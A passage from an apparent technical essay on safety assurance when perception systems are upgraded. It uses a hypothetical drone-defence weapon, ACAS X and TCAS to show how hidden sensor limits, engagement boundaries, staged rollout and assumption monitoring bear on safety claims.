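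Primatech also mentions an optional criterion, "specificity", which requires that the barrier was designed as a safeguard. Accidental constraints fail this by definition. A more practical reason to exclude them is management of change, one of seven core attributes in *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a definition from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers. Engineers must formally review a change to a protection layer before they make it, but they won't review the loss of a layer they don't know about.

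### Testing with perfect perception and with the new sensor

The engineers next put the weapon's decision layer into a simulator and give it the true position, speed and identity of every drone. They have to include drones at least 800 metres away. If they included only the area that the old radar covered, the delivery drone would again cross the base before the 60 seconds were up, and the test would miss the fault. With the wider scene, the weapon fires at a drone even though it has been given data showing that the drone has permission to be there, so better sensing cannot correct the fault.

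The engineers can use a test with perfect perception to locate faults, but not to predict how many drones the weapon will shoot down, because no radar will ever perceive perfectly. For example, if giving the system every target's true identity reduced the wrong-engagement rate from 1% to 0.2%, the decision layer would account for about a fifth of the errors, and improving identification alone could not remove that fifth.

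A machine can also pass the test with perfect perception and fail it with an improved but imperfect sensor, as the hypothetical weapon with the 50% firing threshold would. The engineers therefore repeat the test with the errors they expect from the planned radar. In a simulated year at the base, the weapon wrongly engages about 22 harmless drones, not counting the delivery drones, which exceeds the six that the safety claim allows.

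Several tools can help estimate how a change in perception affects the whole machine. *Suraksha* (Zhao, Hari and colleagues, 2021) varied perception settings in an industrial self-driving system and measured the effect on safety. The system tolerated up to 10% noise and delay even in harder driving situations. Engineers can use this result to judge how much worse perception can get before safety suffers, but to look for accidental constraints they would have to improve perception instead.

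Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate whether a particular perception failure matters to the car's plan. Their program compares the scene the car perceived with plausible versions of the real scene, such as one containing a car that the camera missed. Let *A* be the risk of the planned route in the perceived scene, *B* its risk in the plausible real scene, and θ the highest acceptable risk. The "relative scenario risk" is

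Pr(*B* > θ | *A* ≤ θ),

the probability that the plan is dangerous in reality when it looks acceptable to the car. In 100 simulated failures, this method had twice the score of the best alternative on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms.

In *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to make such judgments 42 times a second and suggest a safer route. They created training examples by deleting road users from recorded scenes. The network gave false alarms in 8.1% of cases and missed 8.5% of the dangers. It also needs another program to flag possible perception failures, so it would be a weak safeguard by itself.

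Both methods test for harm caused by seeing too little. An engineer could adapt the formula to an upgrade by letting *A* be the real risk of the plan made with the old perception system and *B* the real risk of the plan made with the new one. The formula would then give the share of previously safe scenes that the upgrade makes dangerous.

Suppose the old system behaves dangerously in 100 of 10,000 scenes and the new one in 32, but 12 of those 32 were safe with the old system. The adapted measure is 12 out of the 9,900 scenes that were safe before, or about 0.12%. The average would hide those 12 scenes, which are the best place to look for masked faults.

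### Replacing the accidental limit

The two faults at the base need different repairs. The engineers can fix the 60-second rule by adding the missing exemption, much as Waymo corrected its priority rule.

The rise in other errors has a less simple cause. The old radar's range limited how many harmless drones the weapon could shoot at, and the safety claim still depends on that limit. The engineers therefore set an engagement boundary 400 metres from the base. The new radar may track drones out to 800 metres, but the weapon may fire only at those inside the boundary.

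The boundary must not move when the radar's range changes. If the software sets the boundary at the radar's maximum range, the next radar upgrade will move it and undo the repair. The engineers should store the boundary as a separate distance from a fixed point on the map, and only the people responsible for the safety case should be able to change that distance.

| | Original argument | Repaired argument |
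|---|---|---|
| Claim | No more than one wrong engagement in 60 days on average | The same |
| Assumption | The radar detects nothing beyond 400 m (unstated) | The weapon can't fire beyond 400 m, whatever the radar detects |
| Rule for approaching drones | Fire after 60 seconds | Fire after 60 seconds unless the drone has permission |
| Simulated year with the new radar | Fails: about 22 wrong engagements, plus the delivery drones | Passes: about 5.5 wrong engagements and no delivery drones |

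The repaired result assumes that the error rate inside the boundary is still 1% with the new radar, and the engineers have to test that assumption. They also need both repairs. The boundary alone would not have saved the delivery drone, because the weapon fires at it from 200 metres.

If the software uses the radar to decide whether a drone is inside the boundary, one radar error could defeat both the targeting and the limit. Ammunition that destroys itself after 400 metres would enforce the limit without relying on the radar.

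The upgrade still gives an operator time to check what an approaching drone is, because an attacker flying at 40 metres per second takes ten seconds to cover the extra 400 metres. However, the boundary prevents the weapon from stopping an attacker that drops a bomb from 500 metres away. If that danger is serious, the engineers can argue for a wider boundary. To fire out to 800 metres without more frequent errors, they would have to reduce the wrong-engagement rate from 1% to 0.25%.

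### Naming the upgrades that reopen the argument

The repaired safety case should also say when it expires. Leveson uses the word "signpost" for a foreseeable change to which engineers attach a response in advance. The base's signposts would include:

- a sensor with a longer range or a wider field of view;
- software that recognises a new kind of object;
- a new scale for confidence scores;
- a prediction model that looks further ahead or gives different forecasts.

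Engineers should run new tests for each of these changes, even if they expect the change to make the weapon safer. To avoid starting from scratch each time, they can replay stored scenes with the old and new perception systems and concentrate on the scenes where the weapon acts differently.

Even so, testing takes time, and delaying an upgrade that saves lives can cost more than the testing prevents. Let *s* be the number of crashes the upgrade would prevent each month and *t* the number of months that testing takes. Let *p* be the chance that testing finds a serious fault, and *h* the number of crashes that fault would otherwise cause. Testing before release is worthwhile if

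*p* × *h* > *s* × *t*.

Suppose the car upgrade that cut crashes from 120 to 30 did so over a year, preventing 7.5 a month. A month of testing with a 10% chance of finding a fault that would cause 100 crashes prevents ten on average, so it is worth the delay. If the chance is 5%, testing prevents an average of five, so the delay does more harm than good. The probabilities are hard to estimate, but the formula shows why some upgrades need more testing than others.

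Developers can also release the safer uses of a new perception system first. A car could use the new system for braking from the start, while still relying on the old one to determine when it may move off. A weapon could at first use a new camera only to block shots, not to propose them. This keeps much of the benefit during testing, although the machine has to run both systems. Developers still have to test the new braking, because unnecessary stops can also cause crashes.

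### ACAS X, a system designed for new sensors

Aviation engineers have already built a decision layer designed to accommodate changes in its sensors. Airliners now carry a different system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems imminent. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the design of TCAS depends closely on one source of information, radio replies from other aircraft's transponders. Its logic is a large collection of if-then rules, and even small changes require extensive analysis because their effects are hard to predict.

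ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, can also use radar, cameras and the positions that other aircraft broadcast. *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) describes this as a "plug and play" approach to surveillance. The ACAS X tracking software passes on a set of possible situations and their probabilities, while TCAS works from a single best estimate.

The decision layer is a table of costs, which a computer calculates in advance by working backwards from a collision. It calculates them as if the aircraft's sensors were perfect, allowing only for uncertainty about what pilots and other aircraft will do next. Sensor uncertainty enters during the flight. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*, and *C*(*s*, *a*) is the cost in the table of taking action *a* in that situation, ACAS X chooses the action with the lowest

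Σ *b*(*s*) *C*(*s*, *a*).

Suppose another aircraft will pass either above or below. Descending costs 1 if it passes above and 100 if it passes below, and waiting costs 20 either way. With a poor sensor, the probability that it will pass above is 70%. Descending then has an expected cost of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 100 = 30.7, so ACAS X waits. A better sensor raises the probability to 95%. With the same cost table, the expected cost of descending falls to 5.95, so ACAS X issues an advisory to descend. (Climbing is the worst choice in both cases.)

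This design avoids a firing threshold left over from an old camera, because a probability of 95% should mean the same thing whichever sensor produced it. That assumption is the first thing to re-validate. If a new tracker reports 95% when the true figure is 70%, ACAS X will order a descent whose real expected cost is still 30.7.

Engineers also have to check for false tracks. According to American guidance cited in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), the airliner version of ACAS X may issue false warnings after tracking errors, and an aircraft may briefly track itself as a threat. Frequent false warnings can lead crews to switch off the instructions to climb or descend.

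A new sensor may also detect aircraft that the old one missed. TCAS can't detect a glider without a transponder, so it never advises a pilot to avoid one. If a camera lets ACAS X detect gliders, engineers need to test its lookup table with realistic glider flights, because the wrong costs for those encounters would produce bad advice even with a good camera.

Validating ACAS X took a long time even with this design. Its developers spent 15 months alternately simulating and adjusting the system. They flew 279 scripted encounters with the airliner version, then evaluated it for nine months on flights across the United States, and found that the tracker and the traffic alerts still needed changes.

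Some of this work is becoming easier. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a program that searched for likely failures in prototypes of ACAS X, so engineers didn't have to wait for rare ones to appear in random simulations. Katz and colleagues also describe statistical approximations of the simulator, which mean fewer full runs are needed after each adjustment.

### Releasing in stages and monitoring assumptions

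At the base, the engineers can first connect the new radar in "shadow mode", in which the software records when it would fire but can't fire. The next stage might allow shots inside the 400-metre boundary with an operator's approval, and a later one might allow automatic fire there. The engineers should set a pass mark for each stage beforehand.

Shadow mode can also test the case for a wider boundary. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.25%, the engineers need about 1,200 harmless drones in a row without a wrong decision to fire. At six drones a day, one base would need 200 days to collect this evidence, while ten similar bases could do it in 20 days.

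After release, engineers have to monitor the assumptions they could not remove. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators to detect safeguards that may not work as planned. For each indicator, Leveson would have engineers write down the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if the assumption fails.

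| Assumption | How to check | When | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 3.3 harmless drones per km² per day | Count radar tracks and confirm a sample by camera | Weekly | Require approval for every shot |
| The weapon wrongly engages no more than 1% of harmless drones | Review every decision to fire, including those in shadow mode | Monthly, using a year of data | Stop automatic fire |
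| The weapon never fires beyond 400 m | Compare firing logs with the map | After every shot | Take the weapon out of service |
| The list of approved flights is complete | Compare it with air traffic records | Daily | Suspend the missing flights |

The limit of 3.3 drones comes from the safety claim. With more drones, a 1% error rate inside the boundary would cause more than one wrong engagement in 60 days.

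The designers of TCAS made a similar assumption. They allowed for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles and expected this to remain the maximum for 20 years. Leveson argues that someone should monitor the actual density of aircraft, since many of the system's calculations depend on it. But more data doesn't necessarily help. NASA's space shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month before the loss of Columbia, and she writes that none helped to predict it.

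Someone also has to be responsible for each check. TCAS's designers assumed that airlines would train pilots to follow it when an air traffic controller gave a conflicting instruction. One airline had long failed to do this, and apparently nobody was checking. In 2002, one of its crews followed the controller instead of TCAS, and their plane collided with another over Überlingen, Germany.

A period without accidents can lead staff to relax a limit that is still needed. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, call this "practical drift", in which small compromises raise the risk while operations continue without an accident. Suppose the base's staff move the engagement boundary to 450 metres because nothing has gone wrong. The area grows by 27%, and the average time between wrong engagements falls from 66 days to 52, so the safety claim no longer holds.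 More than half of 30-day periods would still pass without a wrong engagement, so the staff could easily conclude that the change was safe. Checking the boundary itself would reveal the problem the same day.
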